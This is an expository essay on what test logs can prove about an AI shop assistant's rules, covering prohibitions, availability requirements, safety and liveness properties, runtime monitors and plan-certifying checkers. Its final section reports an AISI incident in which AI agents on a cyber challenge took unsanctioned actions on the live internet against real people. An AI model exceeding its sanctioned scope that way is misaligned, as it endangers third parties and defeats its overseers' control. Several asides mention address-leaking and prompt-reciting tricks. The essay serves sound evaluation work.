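# Witnesses and counterexamples: what testing can show about permissions and prohibitions

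## Traces, prohibitions and permissions

People who test a program, a machine or an AI model against a set of rules rely on records of what it did when somebody ran it. A single recorded run containing an act proves that the system breaks a rule forbidding that act, or that it meets a rule requiring that the act be possible. Runs without the act are much weaker evidence, because no number of them proves, by itself, that the act is impossible. The philosopher Karl Popper set out the underlying logic in the 1930s, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave one half of it its best-known wording in 1969. This logic matters for AI models because much of what developers and outside evaluators know about a model comes from running it and reading the output.

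### Traces, systems and black-box tests

A *trace* is the record of one run of a system. For a chatbot, that means one conversation, including the user's messages, the replies, and any action the chatbot took in between, such as looking up an order. Computer scientists who verify software usually treat a trace as a sequence of states, and they let it be infinite because some systems, such as operating systems, have no natural last step. Testers have to stop somewhere, so they see only the finite beginning of a run that could have continued. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) call this a partial trace in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, and they use a scheme with three verdicts. A claim about the run is definitely true if it would be true however the run continued, definitely false if it would be false however the run continued, and undecided otherwise.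 For example, suppose the claim is that no address appears in a conversation, and the tester has seen ten messages. If none of them contains an address, the claim is undecided, since the eleventh message could contain one. If the fourth message contains an address, the claim is definitely false, whatever messages follow.

A *system* is whatever produces the traces. For testing, it is the set S of all traces it can produce, including conversations that nobody has had or ever will have. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) illustrates the idea with a minimal model in which a system is a set of input-output pairs. The same input may appear in several pairs, so the model can represent a system that answers the same question differently on different days. Two programs with the same pairs count as one system, even if one runs faster.

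In an AI product, S depends on the model, the instructions the developer puts before every conversation, the tools, the output filters and the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each next word. Changing a filter may therefore create a different system, in which case the old traces are, strictly speaking, evidence about the old system.

A *black-box test* uses only inputs and observed outputs, with no knowledge of how the inputs lead to the outputs. It yields a sample of a few traces from S. The tester knows that every trace in the sample belongs to S, but the sample gives no information about the rest of S and cannot show that it is complete. Torabi Dashti and Basin note that reading the source code, by contrast, can show that a program lacks some behaviour.

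### A shop assistant with two rules

Suppose a shop runs an AI assistant that answers customers' messages, looks up orders and has access to the payment system. The shop gives it two rules. It must never reveal another customer's address, and it may refund up to 50 dollars.

Let A(t) stand for "in trace t the assistant reveals another customer's address". The first rule then has the form

for all t in S: not A(t).

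A rule of this form is a *prohibition*: no trace of the system may contain the act. Now let B(t) stand for "in trace t the assistant refunds an amount of up to 50 dollars". The word "may" in the second rule has several senses, and on one of them the shop is only promising not to object to a refund. Read instead as an option that the assistant must have, the rule becomes

there is a t in S with B(t).

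This is an *availability requirement*. An assistant that cannot issue a refund in any conversation whatever fails it, and an assistant that issues one in a single odd corner of S passes. Torabi Dashti and Basin call such requirements obligations, a word that a reader could easily take for a duty to refund every time. (The phrase "up to" also carries a ceiling. On most readings a refund of 80 dollars would break the shop's policy, but the ceiling is a separate prohibition, "for all t, no refund above 50 dollars", and it behaves like the address rule.)

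Removing traces from S can break an availability requirement but never a prohibition, and the opposite is true of adding traces. A permanently switched-off assistant has no traces, so it satisfies the address rule but fails the refund rule. An imaginary assistant that could produce every conceivable conversation would break the address rule and satisfy the refund rule.

Torabi Dashti and Basin define the two kinds by this response to adding and removing behaviour, which is wise because the wording of a rule is a poor guide to its kind. One of their examples, a requirement that forbids "doing nothing", is an availability requirement even though it is worded as a prohibition. Every system that does anything satisfies it, and adding more behaviour cannot change that.

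### "All", "some" and their negations

Someone who denies that the assistant keeps the address rule is claiming that at least one trace in S has an address in it. Someone who denies that the assistant has the refund option is claiming that every trace in S lacks a refund. Written out:

not (for all t: not A(t)) is the same as: there is a t with A(t)

not (there is a t with B(t)) is the same as: for all t: not B(t)

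To see why, suppose S contains just three traces, t1, t2 and t3. The address rule becomes "not A(t1), and not A(t2), and not A(t3)". Every part must hold, so a single leaking conversation violates the rule. The refund rule becomes "B(t1), or B(t2), or B(t3)", which holds if any part holds and fails only if all three fail. A larger S makes both statements longer, perhaps infinitely long, but the same logic applies.

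A *witness* is a trace that proves an existence claim true, and a *counterexample* is a trace that proves a universal claim false. The same trace can be both, depending on which claim it is used to settle. A log in which the assistant reads out a customer's home address to a stranger is a counterexample to "the assistant never reveals an address" and a witness for "the assistant can reveal an address". Similarly, a log with a 20-dollar refund is a witness for the refund option and a counterexample to the complaint that the assistant never refunds anything. Torabi Dashti and Basin use "witness" both for the observation that establishes a violation and for the one that establishes that a system meets its requirement.

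Put together, the two rules and the two kinds of evidence give four cases.

| Rule | One trace with the act | A thousand traces without the act |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant must never reveal another customer's address (for all t: not A(t)) | Proves that the assistant breaks the rule. The trace is a counterexample. | Leaves the matter open. The assistant may never reveal an address, or the testers may have missed the conversations in which it does. |
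| The assistant must be able to refund up to 50 dollars (there is a t with B(t)) | Proves that the assistant meets the requirement. The trace is a witness. | Leaves the matter open. The assistant may have no way to refund, or the testers may have missed the conversations in which it does. |

People misread the right-hand column. Suppose the assistant gives out addresses only to users who claim to be a courier standing at the wrong door, and gives refunds only after the user types in a valid order number. If none of the thousand testers thought to make that claim or had a valid order number, the logs would look the same as if the assistant could do neither thing. The verdict is therefore the same in both rows, even though a shop owner will find a thousand conversations without a leak reassuring and suspect a broken payment system after a thousand without a refund.

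Either reaction may be a sensible bet. How sensible it is depends on how the testers chose their conversations and how often the act occurs when it can occur at all. These are questions about rates, which the logic of "all" and "some" does not cover.

If a customer asks for 20 dollars back and the assistant declines, the log is one more trace without a refund, so it belongs in the right-hand column. The requirement is met if at least one trace in S contains a refund. A refusal in one conversation does not rule that out, so it is not a counterexample, although it is easy to mistake for one.

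### Popper on ravens and natural laws

The older of the two classic statements comes from the philosophy of science. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959; first published in German in 1934) contrasts "all ravens are black" with "there are black ravens". Popper calls the first kind of statement strictly universal and the second strictly existential, and he observes that the negation of either kind is always a statement of the other. For example, "not all ravens are black" means that there is a raven of another colour.

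Popper then states the laws of nature in the same form as the shop's first rule. The law of the conservation of energy, for example, can be written as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Popper writes that laws in this form resemble prohibitions because they rule certain things out, and that an observation can refute them for the same reason. Anyone who accepts a report that a perpetual motion machine exists in a particular place has to give up the law. But no report of a single event contradicts "there are white ravens", because finding a black raven in one place doesn't rule out a white one elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* similarly notes that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place does not establish that nobody could see one somewhere else.

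Popper's reason is that such statements have no limits in space or time, and nobody can search the whole world. For the same reason, nobody can prove a universal law true. Each kind of statement can therefore be decided in only one direction, or is "unilaterally decidable" in his phrase. This asymmetry comes from the evidence, which always consists of reports about single things, and not from the logic of "all" and "some", which is symmetrical.

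Popper used falsifiability to separate empirical science from everything else, so he classed isolated existence claims, which can't be falsified, as "metaphysical". A tester has no reason to exclude them. The refund rule is an existence claim that matters to the shop, and one good log is enough to prove it.

Popper recognized that respectable physics includes existence claims, such as the claim that there is an element with atomic number 72, hafnium. All attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr derived several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The claim that the element exists was of little use to searchers by itself, but it became testable when combined with a theory. Knowledge of how the shop's assistant works inside could similarly help someone who suspects that it has no refund option to test that suspicion.

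In a passage reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), however, Popper denies that anyone can conclusively disprove a theory, because a defender can always say that the experimental results are unreliable. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of the same book, he adds that a few stray observations are hardly enough to overthrow a theory, and he asks for a reproducible effect.

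Only part of this carries over to the shop. The address rule covers every trace, including flukes, so a genuine log of a leak refutes it even if nobody can reproduce the leak. Doubt about the record does carry over. Somebody has to decide whether the log is authentic, whether it came from this version of the assistant, and whether the address belongs to another customer or the model made it up.

### Dijkstra on bugs

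Popper's claim about ravens covers all of space and time. A program has fewer cases, but there can still be too many to try, even for a single component. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970; first written in August 1969) gives the example of a computer at Dijkstra's university that, according to its documentation, had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2 to the power 54, or about 18 million billion, different multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore only do what Dijkstra calls "testing by sampling". Any feasible sample covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

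He also explains that we want every possible multiplication to be right, even though the machine will perform almost none of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. The shop states its address rule over every possible conversation for the same reason, although hardly any of them will take place.

From this Dijkstra inferred that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...", a remark programmers have quoted ever since. It ends the section on reliability in the *Notes*, where he labels it a corollary, and it also appears in his *Structured programming* (August 1969), again on the ground that there are far too many inputs. He concluded that programmers should stop treating their programs as black boxes and should give them a structure they can reason about.

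Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, complains about how people respond when testing shows that a program has a bug. Everyone accepts that a single counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture, he observes, but when a program fails, its author will explain that it went wrong only in a very special case.

Dijkstra had in mind bugs where a program does something it should not, such as computing a wrong product or, in the shop, leaking an address. It is a different kind of bug when the assistant cannot make a refund that it should be able to make. Torabi Dashti and Basin have since sharpened Dijkstra's remark to cover both kinds.

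## What "may" can mean: allowed, open, able

Treating the shop's refund rule as a claim about traces depends on one of several readings of "may". "The assistant may refund up to 50 dollars" can mean that the shop's rules allow such a refund. It can also mean that the assistant, as the shop has set it up, leaves the refund open, so that at least one trace in S contains one. Some people would also use the sentence, perhaps with "can" in place of "may", to say that the model inside the assistant is able to issue a refund, meaning that it could do so if it had the right tools and nothing stood in its way. Whether the sentence is true depends on the rulebook under the first reading, the deployed product under the second, and the model under the third.

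### Six combinations

The model is normally able to do an open act, because some trace contains that act. The exceptions are lucky guesses and acts that another part of the product performs without the model. The three claims are otherwise independent, which leaves six combinations, all of which can occur in a single shop assistant.

| Rules | Deployed system | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
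| Allowed | Open | Able | The assistant refunds 20 dollars for a broken cup. |
| Allowed | Closed | Able | The rules let the assistant quote a manufacturer's phone number, but a privacy filter deletes all phone numbers from its replies. |
| Allowed | Closed | Unable | The rules let the assistant judge damage from a photo, but the model reads only text. |
| Forbidden | Open | Able | The assistant reveals another customer's address to a user who poses as a courier. |
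| Forbidden | Closed | Able | The model can enter a refund of 80 dollars, but the payment system rejects anything above 50. |
| Forbidden | Closed | Unable | The rules forbid the assistant to recognize customers' faces in photos, and the model reads only text. |

The logs never show the assistant giving out the manufacturer's phone number or judging the photo of the damaged cup. If the shop removes the filter, the assistant can start giving out the number, but no change to the filters will enable a text-only model to judge a photo. A single settings change would also allow an 80-dollar refund, so a shop that relies on the payment cap should test again whenever somebody edits it.

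Rules exist for cases like the leaked address. In *Compositional Refinement of Policies in UML*, Solhaug and Stølen extend a standard diagram notation for software design to express policies, which they define as sets of rules governing the choices in a system's behaviour. They point out that a system can generally do more than its policy prescribes. A rule against face recognition has no effect while the shop's model cannot process images, but it could have one if the shop upgrades the model.

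The rule about judging photos allows something impossible, which may seem odd. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *Norms and Existence*, asked whether "may" entails "can", as "ought" does according to a principle associated with Kant. If permission is only the absence of a prohibition, it does not, and people have permission to do many things they cannot do. He adopted the principle that permissions somebody issues do presuppose ability, though he regarded this as a decision about how to shape the concept of a norm, not something one could prove. He also considered a compromise in which anyone can give a permission regardless of the recipient's abilities, but the recipient can have or enjoy it only if they are able to do the thing.

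Here "allowed" means only that the shop's rulebook contains the sentence about photos, which it does whatever the model can do. Even on von Wright's stricter view, allowing an act does not make it open. He means a general ability, which people keep when somebody prevents them from using it on a particular occasion. A swimmer can still swim when the pool is shut, and the model can still quote a phone number while the filter deletes the digits.

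### Weak and strong permission

Logicians usually define permission as the absence of an obligation not to do something. In symbols, this is Pp = ¬O¬p, where P means permission, O means obligation and ¬ means "not". *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) credits the idea to von Wright. He founded deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in 1951 on the observation that permission relates to obligation as possibility relates to necessity.

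A permission concerns courses of action that comply with the rules, not whether the assistant can produce any of them. The formula probably encourages people to treat a permission as a claim that some trace exists, because it has the same shape as the rule that "there is a trace with a refund" means "not every trace lacks a refund".

On the standard definition, an act is permitted whenever no rule forbids it. Von Wright had accepted this definition, but he rejected it in *The Analysis of Norms*, an earlier chapter of the same book. He argued that nobody can list all conceivable acts, because new ones keep appearing. His example is that nobody could get drunk before people had discovered how to distil alcohol. Every lawgiver therefore has no view on many acts, and these differ from the acts the lawgiver has considered and decided to allow.

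Von Wright calls an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if no rule forbids it and the authority's rules also cover it. Roughly, this means that the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it, although a strong permission may also follow from other rules without the authority noticing. A weak permission is not a norm at all in his view. The shop's rules make no mention of poetry, so if a customer wants a birthday poem to go with a gift, the assistant has weak permission to write one. It has strong permission to refund 20 dollars. (Some logicians use "strong permission" for the different idea that every way of doing the act is acceptable, and *Obligation free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* notes the ambiguity.)

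Permitting something that no rule forbids can protect it from later bans. The Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin illustrated this with a story that Hansen and van der Torre retell. A king called Rex appoints a Minister who can issue binding commands but cannot change Rex's own commands and permissions. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays, and the Minister then bans hunting for the whole week. The ban doesn't apply on Saturdays, but it would have if Rex had merely never forbidden hunting. Similarly, if head office outranks a branch manager and has expressly allowed refunds, the manager may be free to ban the poems but not the refunds.

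Rulebooks also differ in how they treat acts they do not mention. Some have a general rule allowing whatever they do not forbid. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which deals with AI agents in security work, requires more than weak permission. The contract must allow each effect the agent attempts, such as opening a network connection, and must not explicitly forbid it.

Von Wright saw a problem with the general version of this approach, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden". If the rules permit neither doing something nor leaving it undone, this version forbids both, and nobody can comply. A version that covers only doing things avoids the problem. The security contract is such a version because it applies only to attempted effects, so an agent that attempts nothing satisfies it.

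Bulygin and Carlos Alchourrón also distinguished norms from norm-propositions, which are statements about what a body of rules contains. *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions* (Åqvist 2008) explains how they gave each its own logic. The shop's owner makes a rule by writing "the assistant may refund up to 50 dollars" in the rulebook, while a tester who copies that sentence into a report describes the rulebook and could be wrong about it.

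In such a report, "weakly permitted" means that the rulebook contains no rule against the act, and "strongly permitted" means that it contains a rule allowing it. Unlike von Wright's definition, this one makes it possible for a rulebook to both allow and forbid the same act. A rulebook can also do neither, as with the poems. The two kinds of permission therefore coincide only if the rulebook has no contradictions and no gaps.

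That is a lot to expect when different people write different parts. Solhaug and Stølen mention a network whose configuration policy obliges it to do something, while the permissions are in a separate security policy. The obligation does not itself authorize the action. If the security policy doesn't authorize it either, the two policies conflict, and somebody has to resolve the conflict before anyone can enforce them.

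### Why logs cannot settle a permission

Suppose two shops run identical assistants, with the same set S of possible traces. One shop's rulebook allows refunds of up to 50 dollars, and the other's forbids all refunds. A log in which the assistant refunds 20 dollars could come from either shop, and so could a log in which it declines. Every trace is compatible with both rulebooks, so a trace can show that a refund happened, but no number of traces can show whether it was allowed.

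To find out whether the refund was allowed, the tester has to read the rules. The philosopher Risto Hilpinen disagrees with Alchourrón about whether norms and reports about norms need separate logics, but he too holds that a descriptive statement of a norm owes its truth to the system of norms it refers to. (A log may of course quote the rulebook, for example if a user persuades the assistant to recite its instructions. That is evidence about the rules in the way that a photocopy would be, except that the assistant may have made them up.)

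The tester also has to check the rulebook to find out whether the shop forbids revealing addresses. If it does, a trace can show that the assistant broke the rule. The assistant can't break a permission to refund, because it complies whether it refunds or declines.

In *No Certificate, No Execution*, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) propose that software check each of an AI agent's planned traces before anything happens. A component called a Permissibility Machine compares the plan with a policy and either issues a certificate, rejects the plan, or refers it to a human or a stronger checker. Another component carries out the plan only if it has a certificate. For a payment, the certificate might establish that a human approval is recent and applies to this payment, and that the amount is within the limits. The machine has to examine the whole trace because steps that are acceptable individually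 can together violate the policy. If the policy allows five queries to a protected database within a certain period, six queries break it, even if the agent had authority to make each of them.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues describe a certificate as a checkable witness that a trace is permissible. The certificate proves that the trace is allowed even if nobody ever carries it out, so it is not a witness in the testers' sense. The shop could hold a valid certificate for a 20-dollar refund and still be unable to make the refund because the payment system is down.

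A missing certificate does not show that a trace is forbidden, either. Under the framework, the machine must never certify a forbidden trace, but failing to certify some allowed ones is acceptable. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans break the policy, and the machine rejects all 10 but also fails to certify 15 of the other 90. Then 75 plans go ahead. Like the manufacturer's phone number, the 15 good plans it failed to certify are allowed and within the agent's ability, but closed.

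A machine that never issued a certificate would meet the framework's safety condition but leave no option open. The paper's proof that the agent executes only permitted traces assumes, as an axiom, that the machine never certifies a bad plan. The proof does not establish whether anyone can build such a machine for a realistic policy.

### Who can break a permission

An assistant that has permission to make refunds and never makes one has broken no rule, but a customer who was counting on a refund may still have a fair complaint against somebody. *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (Pace and Schapachnik, 2012) offers a way to identify who is at fault. It models a contract between two parties in which some actions need both of them to take part. In its example, John has permission to withdraw cash from his bank account, and the paper takes this to mean that the bank will not refuse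 or hinder him if he tries. John cannot breach the clause, however rarely he visits, but the bank breaches it if it leaves him no suitable way to withdraw.

To make the opportunity fair, the bank must offer, whenever the permission is in force, at least one step that includes the withdrawal, lets John do everything the contract obliges him to do, and involves nothing the contract forbids him to do. If John must pay a fee and must not steal, the bank cannot satisfy the clause with a withdrawal that stops him paying the fee or requires him to steal. If John needs no cooperation from the bank, as with a permission to tear up his own bank statements, the bank cannot breach the permission.

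John would break his duty to pay the fee if he took a step that did not include the payment, and a record of his steps would show it. The bank breaks the permission if it is in a state where the withdrawal is unavailable, even if John never asks for one. A record of their actions may not show this violation, because it does not cover options that nobody tried. Pace and Schapachnik observe that violations of permissions have always been hard to formalize, mainly because formalizing them requires considering what would have happened if the holder had acted.

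In the shop, it matters who holds the permission. If the assistant holds it, the shop can breach it by installing a filter that blocks refunds, but the assistant breaches nothing by never offering one. If the shop wrote the rule for its customers' benefit, the customers hold the permission, and the assistant is on the side that owes them an opportunity to get a refund. The shop is then in breach if there is no conversation in which the assistant can give a refund, whether the cause is a filter, a missing connection to the payment system or the way the developer trained the model.

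What the authority and others owe the holder of a permission depends on how strong the permission is. In what von Wright calls a toleration, the authority undertakes only not to interfere. If it also forbids others to hinder the holder, the holder has what he calls a right, and if it commands others to enable the holder, the holder has a claim. His example is a constitutional "right to work". If no employer has a job for Mr. X, nobody has hindered him, but he still cannot exercise his right, and one may argue that the right is empty unless it amounts to a claim. The shop's assistant could be in the same position. If nobody connected it to the payment system, nobody has violated a right to issue refunds, because nobody blocked them. But if the assistant had a claim, whoever was supposed to connect it has violated that claim.

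### What testers test

A tester who receives the refund rule and runs the assistant to find a trace with a refund is testing the availability requirement. One can object that the shop wrote a permission instead, and that whether a permission holds depends on the rulebook. Refunds are still allowed when the payment system is down, just as people are still free to travel when the trains are on strike. A report that "the refund permission failed" would be false, and it might lead somebody to change a correct rulebook.

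The objection is right about the wording, and a careful tester should report that the refund option is missing without mentioning the permission. But the shop very likely wanted more than a permission. An assistant that has no means of making refunds is consistent with a rule that merely allows them, but few shops would write "may refund up to 50 dollars" with that assistant in mind. They want something closer to von Wright's claim, in which somebody has to make the refund possible. Torabi Dashti and Basin's word for an availability requirement, "obligation", then makes more sense, because the requirement obliges whoever builds and configures the assistant.

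This reply does not work for every "may". The assistant has weak permission to write birthday poems, but nobody asked for an assistant that can write them, so a tester who marks it down for lacking the option has invented a requirement. The same applies to things the shop merely tolerates, such as jokes. The tester has to ask the people who wrote the rule which permissions come with an availability requirement, because logic does not determine this.

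The tester should also ask them how much availability they had in mind. A single refund anywhere in S meets the plain requirement, even if the assistant gives refunds only to customers who write in verse. A shop with such an assistant would probably want a more demanding requirement. Pace and Schapachnik expect the bank to keep the option open at every point where the permission holds, and Solhaug and Stølen require some continuation with the permitted act whenever the rule applies.

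## How one trace refutes a prohibition

A log in which the shop's assistant reveals another customer's address proves that the assistant breaks the address rule, even if the tester stopped watching before the conversation ended, because nothing later in the conversation could put things right. With some other prohibitions, something later could, so a tester can watch a system break one and never be able to prove it.

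### Beginnings that nothing can repair

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states. (A run that stops counts as one that repeats its last state forever.) A requirement on single runs is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Writing P for the requirement, this means:

for every run r that breaks P, there is a number i such that the first i states of r, followed by any continuation whatever, break P.

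"Safety" is a technical term here. A rule that the assistant must answer customers in the order in which they wrote is a safety property, even though nobody gets hurt if the assistant breaks it.

Suppose a tester stops a conversation after the fourth message, in which the assistant has given a stranger another customer's home address. Call these four messages m. The proof that the assistant breaks the rule has four steps.

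1. The assistant produced m, so S contains at least one complete trace t that begins with m. The tester does not know how t continues.
2. Every trace that begins with m has the address in its fourth message, so every such trace contains the forbidden act.
3. Therefore t contains the forbidden act, however it continues.
4. The rule requires every trace in S to lack the act. Since t is in S and contains it, the assistant breaks the rule.

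Only the second step can fail. An apology in the fifth message does not undo the violation, because the stranger has already seen the address. But if the rule were that the assistant must tell the shop about any revealed address before the conversation ends, m would not settle whether the assistant broke it, because the report could still come in the fifth message. None of the steps depends on how many other conversations the tester had or how the tester chose them.

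Steps that are harmless individually can together form an irreparable beginning. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a policy that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The policy allows either action alone, and it allows writing before reading. A run that reads and then writes becomes irreparable at the write, and a judge who looked at each step separately would miss the violation.

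A conversation that has kept a rule so far does not prove that the rule will be kept. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) studies monitors, programs that watch a running system and issue verdicts they cannot take back. Suppose a monitor accepted every conversation that keeps the address rule and rejected every conversation that breaks it. A conversation in which nobody has typed anything yet keeps the rule, so the monitor would have to accept it. Because its verdicts are final, it would then have accepted every possible continuation, including those that leak the address. If runs can stop at any point, such a monitor can exist only for rules that every run satisfies or no run satisfies.

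### Waiting for a reply

Now suppose the shop adds a rule that the assistant eventually replies to every question. This is still a prohibition, since it forbids traces in which a question is never answered, and removing traces can never break it. But a customer who has waited three weeks has no counterexample, because the reply could arrive tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a *liveness property*. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would satisfy it. One of their examples is the requirement that a program eventually finishes. No finite beginning of a run can refute a liveness property, because every possible continuation would have to violate it.

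Torabi Dashti and Basin show that, among requirements on single runs, a tester who sees finite beginnings of finitely many runs can refute safety properties and no others. If the tester could watch infinite runs in full, any of these requirements could be refuted.

The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "The assistant replies within 60 seconds" is a safety property, and a log with a question followed by 61 seconds of silence refutes it. This requirement is stricter than the original. An assistant that replies after two minutes misses the deadline but does eventually reply, so a timeout doesn't prove that the assistant never replies. Most shops should accept the stricter requirement, since they never meant to allow a reply after three weeks. Closing the conversation works in a similar way. If the shop ends every chat after an hour, the log of a closed chat is a complete trace, because no reply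 can arrive later.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement on single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property excludes runs with an irreparable beginning, and the liveness property excludes runs that break the requirement even though, at every point, they could still have met it. Suppose that, once the shop has approved a refund, the assistant must eventually issue it and must not ask for a card number before doing so. A log in which the assistant asks for the card number first refutes the rule. If the log contains only forty apologies for the delay, it doesn't refute the rule, because the assistant could still issue the refund.

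A single reply proves that the assistant answered that question, but for some requirements, no finite record can show whether a run meets them. Aceto and colleagues consider the requirement that a system's recovery event occurs only finitely many times. After any finite record, the run could continue with no more recoveries, which would meet the requirement, or with endlessly many, which would violate it.

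### Digits and zeros

A record can also fail to reveal a violation when the system answers immediately. Torabi Dashti and Basin imagine a program that outputs real numbers, which a tester reads digit by digit. Every output must be strictly less than the square root of 2, which is 1.41421356... If the program outputs exactly the square root of 2, it breaks the requirement, but a tester who has read 1.4142 cannot rule out that the remaining digits are all zeros, which would put the number below the limit. Reading further does not help, because however many digits the tester reads, some slightly smaller number begins with the same digits.

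If the requirement is "at most the square root of 2", an output of exactly the square root of 2 is allowed, and every output that breaks the requirement exceeds the limit by some margin. A tester who has read 1.41422 knows the number is too large, whatever digits follow. The tester may need to read more digits when the margin is smaller, but a finite number is always enough.

Digits can sometimes refute the strict version, which requires an output less than the square root of 2. An output that begins with 1.5, for example, violates it. But the strict version is not refutable, because a refutable requirement is one where every violation can be detected, and no finite number of digits can show that a program outputs exactly the square root of 2. A requirement like this is refutable only if the permitted outputs include their own boundary. Similarly, a run satisfies a safety property if every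 finite beginning of the run could be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

Torabi Dashti and Basin also consider the requirement that a program outputs zero for only finitely many inputs. Only infinitely many observations could refute this requirement, because a program that outputs zero for a million inputs may still satisfy it. (If the limit were five inputs, six zeros would be enough.) They add that this depends on what a tester can observe. Measurements other than outputs, such as a device's electromagnetic radiation, can sometimes reveal more about the device. Their theory cannot determine whether a suitable measurement exists, because that depends on facts about the world.

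### Requirements that take several traces

If zero is allowed for up to five inputs, none of the six zeros breaks the requirement by itself, and the counterexample is all six together. Rules about equal treatment have the same structure. Suppose the shop requires that two customers with the same order and the same complaint get the same first decision, whatever their names are. Anna asks for 20 dollars back for a broken cup and gets it. Ben sends an identical message about an identical cup, and the assistant declines. Each log is acceptable on its own, because the assistant may refund but need not. Together they refute the requirement

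for all t and u in S: if t and u present the same case, the first decision is the same in both.

The word "first" matters. Without it, the assistant could change its mind in its next message to Ben and repair the difference.

Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on a system's whole set of traces *hyperproperties*, and they extend the idea of an irreparable beginning to them. A finite set of finite beginnings is irreparable if every system that can produce all of them breaks the requirement. If k beginnings are always enough to expose a violation, they call the requirement k-safety. The address rule needs one beginning and the equal treatment rule needs two. One of their two-trace examples, from computer security, requires that if two runs start out looking the same to a user who is not cleared to see secrets, they must keep looking the same to that user.

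Other requirements take more traces. Suppose a system stores a secret as k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never give out all of them. If each run outputs one share, it takes k runs to prove a violation. Similarly, Torabi Dashti and Basin mention the claim that a curve is a circle. Any three points not in a straight line lie on some circle, so they cannot refute the claim, but a fourth point off that circle can.

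When a requirement compares several traces, the tester has to create comparable ones on purpose, for instance by sending the same complaint under two names. A thousand logs from customers with unrelated complaints contain no comparable pair, so they cannot expose unequal treatment however badly the assistant behaves. Clarkson and Schneider prove that one can treat k runs side by side as a single run of a larger system, which turns a k-safety requirement into an ordinary safety property. The shop can therefore file Anna's and Ben's conversations as one double log. Once the two first decisions differ, nothing later in that log can repair the violation.

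The two logs refute the rule as written, even if the assistant chooses its answers partly at random and Anna might get a different decision if she asked twice. But the shop may only have wanted Anna and Ben to have equal chances, and one pair of logs cannot refute that because it is a claim about rates.

Some hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite set of traces. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the requirement that the mean response time over all of a system's runs is at most one second. However many slow runs a tester records, the system might have enough fast ones to bring the mean down. A maximum time for each response would avoid the problem, as the deadline for replies does.

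Other requirements fail because they require some further trace to exist. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, write security policies as formulas that begin with "for all runs" or "there is a run". Policies that begin "for all pairs of runs" can resemble the equal treatment rule, but others have the form "for every run there is another run". In the shop, this could be a rule that whenever Anna can get a refund, there must be some conversation in which Ben can get one for the same cup. Anna's refund and a hundred refusals to Ben do not refute this rule, because Ben may succeed in a conversation that nobody has tried. Removing traces can break the rule, so it is not a prohibition, though it closely resembles the rule about first decisions.

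### When the judge is wrong

The proof about the leaked address assumes that the fourth message contains another customer's address. A person or program has to check this, and one that checks thousands of logs will make mistakes.

Suppose a tester collects 10,000 conversations, none of which contains a leak, and has a program judge them. The program wrongly flags 0.1% of clean conversations, perhaps because it mistakes the address of the shop's warehouse for a customer's home. The expected number of false counterexamples is

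10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

If the errors are independent, the chance that the program flags nothing is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A tester who trusts the program will almost certainly report that the assistant breaks a rule it kept in all of these conversations.

A single counterexample is enough to refute a prohibition, so a single false alarm is enough to refute it wrongly. More testing makes this worse. With the same program, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% after 100 clean conversations and about 63% after 1,000. (The opposite mistake, overlooking a real leak, can hide a counterexample, but it cannot produce a false proof.)

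Checking ten logs by hand takes little work, and the reader should check all of them, because if the assistant had leaked one address and the program had caught it, the true counterexample would be one of about eleven flags. A second program with independent errors at the same rate would reduce the expected number of false alarms from 10 to 0.01. But I would not count on independence, because two programs could easily make the same mistake about the warehouse.

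For some rules, no automatic judge can recognize every violation. In a version of an example from Torabi Dashti and Basin, an assistant that answers questions about computer programs must never say that a program will run forever when it in fact stops. A judge can confirm a violation by running the program until it stops. Suppose instead that the assistant must never say that a program will stop when it in fact runs forever. To confirm a violation, the judge would have to establish that the program never stops. No procedure can do this for every program, so the log may be a counterexample that nobody can identify as one.

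### Which rule, and which system

Even when the judge is right about what happened, the trace refutes a claim only if the rule covers the act and the claim is about the configuration that was tested. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, made public a case in which both conditions matter.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, which the institute ran 122 times with AI agents using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Its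 investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI identified the actions by combining automated scanning of the transcripts with expert review, which is sensible because an automated judge can easily raise false alarms.

These traces refute the claim that Mythos 5, with internet access and without those filters, never takes unsanctioned action against real people, and they refute the same claim about GPT-5.6 Sol. One action by each model would have been enough. The others help show how persistent and serious the behaviour was, but they are not 19 separate failures, since AISI attributes most of them to one sustained effort by a single agent.

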